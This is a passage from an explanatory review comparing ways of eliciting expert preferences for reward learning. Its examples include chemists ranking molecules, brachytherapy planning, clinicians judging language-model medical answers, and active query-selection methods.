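On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the model's score rose from about 0.6 with 1,000 answers to just over 0.74 with 5,000, and it was still rising when data collection ended. The chemists had to give thousands of answers, or about 140 each, even though the system selected the pairs whose predictions were least certain.

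The chemists' expertise also changed the questions. After the first pilot, they complained that in some pairs both molecules were bad options because they contained parts known to cause problems. The researchers then used Novartis's existing rules to remove such molecules. Agreement was no higher in the second pilot, but the pairs and many of the chemists were different, so comparing the two pilots doesn't show whether the filter helped.

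A written formula might not have replaced many of the comparisons, because the learned score correlated at no more than 0.4 with standard measures, including one for how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs. So the chemists' choices reflected something not captured by those measures. No group in the study gave reasons or rules, and the article doesn't report the time per answer, so it can't show whether reasons or rules would have saved time.

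The time experts spent answering is easier to justify because both the model and the answers can be reused. Novartis was already applying the model to several projects when the article appeared, and *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (2025) reused 1,000 of the answers to test language models. But when the researchers used the model's score to design new molecules, they had to stop before scores went beyond the usual range, because past that point the program produced odd and even invalid structures.

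### Thirty minutes to plan a treatment

Brachytherapy treats cancer with a radiation source placed in or near the tumour. The planner has to give the tumour a high dose but protect nearby organs, often while the patient is under anaesthetic. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) tests a planning system that uses the planner's knowledge directly.

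For each objective, the expert states a target and a limit. For example, the plan should cover more than 95% of the tumour and must cover more than 90%. The bladder should receive less than 513 centigrays (a unit of radiation dose) and must receive less than 601. The system shows a few plans, the expert changes one target or limit, and the system updates its estimates and shows new plans. It treats the stated numbers as imprecise evidence of what the expert wants, so later changes can correct them.

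One domain expert used this system and three others on three past patients' cases, with a 30-minute limit. The researchers scored each plan against the one clinicians had approved, with a score of 1 meaning that the two were equally good on average across six objectives.

| How the expert gave feedback | Average score |
|---|---|
| Targets and limits | 1.11 |
| Ranking all the plans shown | 0.82 |
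| Ranking some of the plans | 0.80 |
| Choosing between two plans | 0.80 |

In one case, the expert found a plan that covered 96.0% of the tumour and gave the bladder 436 centigrays, better on both counts than the approved plan's 95.6% and 458 centigrays. With pairwise choices, the expert struggled to improve on 89.0% coverage and 556 centigrays.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to a direct test, because a specialist did realistic work under a time limit and also tried plain comparisons. But one person and three cases are too few to tell how other planners would do, and an average can hide a poor result on one organ. The expert also had 30 minutes with every method, so the study found better plans in the same time but didn't measure how much time each method saved. Planning by hand normally takes 30 to 60 minutes.

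Chen and colleagues also asked 21 online workers to choose magazine covers that balanced realism against vivid colour. The workers rated targets and limits as more expressive than pairwise choices, but also as more effort (3.75 out of 5, compared with 2.75). In a separate test, once people had used the system four times, they were better at stopping soon after finding a good image. So learning an unfamiliar format also takes time up front, which someone who plans treatments every week would make up sooner than someone who does it once.

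### When clinicians prefer the less safe answer

A quick comparison saves no time if it misses what the expert was hired to judge. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between language models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, where a negative score means a clinically significant failure.

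The model that clinicians preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate among the models listed. Llama 3.3 70B came second to last in preference but failed in only 6.8%. Some popular models also had low failure rates, such as third-place DeepSeek-Chat at 5.0%. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these figures don't establish which models are safer. They suggest only that a high preference score does not guarantee a safe model.

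Elhassan and colleagues then found that length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. They describe the first three as surface features, which is debatable for completeness, since an answer that leaves out a warning can be dangerous.

To correct the ranking, they reversed a choice whenever the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher for accuracy or harmlessness. This correction needs far more input than the choices alone, as the platform had collected about 376,000 ratings, or roughly 14 per comparison. Clinicians would spend less time if they scored only the criteria that matter most for safety, much as physicians who write criteria can concentrate on serious mistakes.

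Comparisons have an advantage when quality is hard to define. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts scored paintings from 1 to 5 and also picked the better painting in each pair. Pairwise choices improved agreement most on subjective qualities such as artistic conception, probably because experts differ in how they use a five-point scale. But the resulting rankings have no fixed units, so they can't show whether the best painting in one category is better than the best in another.

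### Knowledgeable users and novices

The best format may also depend on how much the person knows. In *Understanding the Effect of Adaptive Preference Elicitation Methods on User Satisfaction of a Recommender System* (2009), Knijnenburg and Willemsen studied a system that recommends ways to save energy. They reported that setting the importance of attributes directly worked better for knowledgeable users, while judging examples worked better for novices. In *Each to His Own* (2011), Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen compared five ways of using such a system. Most people, and experts in particular, were most satisfied with a hybrid that combined stated preferences with preferences inferred from their behaviour. Novices seemed to benefit more from a plain list of the most popular energy-saving measures.

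These findings support asking a cook about features and a newcomer about examples. But they mainly concern how people experienced the system, and people can be satisfied with a format that takes longer.

A better display can help too. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, grouped similar robot movements on screen and let people compare whole groups. Experts gave 86.7% more preferences this way than they did by comparing pairs for the same amount of time, so each preference took a little over half as long. But preferences from the same group judgement overlap, so the information gained does not increase by the same percentage.

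### Saving questions without an expert

The strongest argument for plain comparisons is that almost anyone can answer them. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, Bewley and Lecue (2022) point out that such comparisons demand little mental effort and "little domain expertise or training". Suppose ordinary contractors can do the comparisons for the kitchen tasks, and a minute of the cook's time costs as much as eight of theirs. Her 20-minute briefing then costs as much as 160 contractor minutes and saves five contractor minutes per task, so it recovers its cost after 32 tasks. This argument applies only where contractors can judge the result, so it covers judging whether a robot is walking but not whether a dose of bicarbonate is safe.

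Bewley and Lecue also offer a way to use expertise after the comparisons. Their method learns a reward function as a tree of simple tests, such as whether a speed is above a certain value, with a reward at the end of each branch. A specialist could check the tree for mistakes, which may take less time than answering the comparisons that produced it.

Better statistics can reduce the number of questions whoever answers them. To choose informative questions, a system has to know how uncertain it is, which is difficult for a neural network. Describing the uncertainty of 10,000 parameters and the connections between them takes a table of 100 million numbers. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by tracking only a few combinations of parameters:

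θ = θ\* + Az

Here θ contains all the network's parameters, θ\* is a starting point, A contains a small number of directions in which the parameters can move, and z is how far they have moved in each one. The method works as follows:

1. The system trains the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and records how its parameters change.
2. It finds the directions that account for most of the change. With 100 directions, the table shrinks to 10,000 numbers.
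3. After each new answer, it updates a bell-shaped distribution over z, using a technique that engineers also use to track moving objects from noisy measurements.
4. It draws many possible reward functions from this distribution and picks the question with the highest information gain.

On standard collections of simulated robot behaviour, this method needed no more comparisons than four other ways of estimating uncertainty, and sometimes fewer. It was also much faster to compute, which matters if an expert has to wait for the next question.

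The rule by Ellis and colleagues, which ignores differences between reward functions that don't affect behaviour, also reduces the number of questions needed. For each possible answer to a question, their system draws pairs of reward functions that would still be plausible and measures how closely each pair agrees, for example on how to rank trips. It then asks the question that leads to the most agreement on average. The researchers report results up to 85% better than with information gain when the learned reward has to work in a new setting.

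These methods don't require an expert, but they can be combined with expert knowledge. Ellis and colleagues started from an uninformative prior and note that domain knowledge could replace it. But the two savings overlap. If better selection halves the time for comparisons in every kitchen task, a task takes 7.5 minutes without the cook's briefing and 5 minutes with it. The briefing then saves 2.5 minutes per task instead of 5, so it takes eight tasks instead of four to make up the time spent on it.
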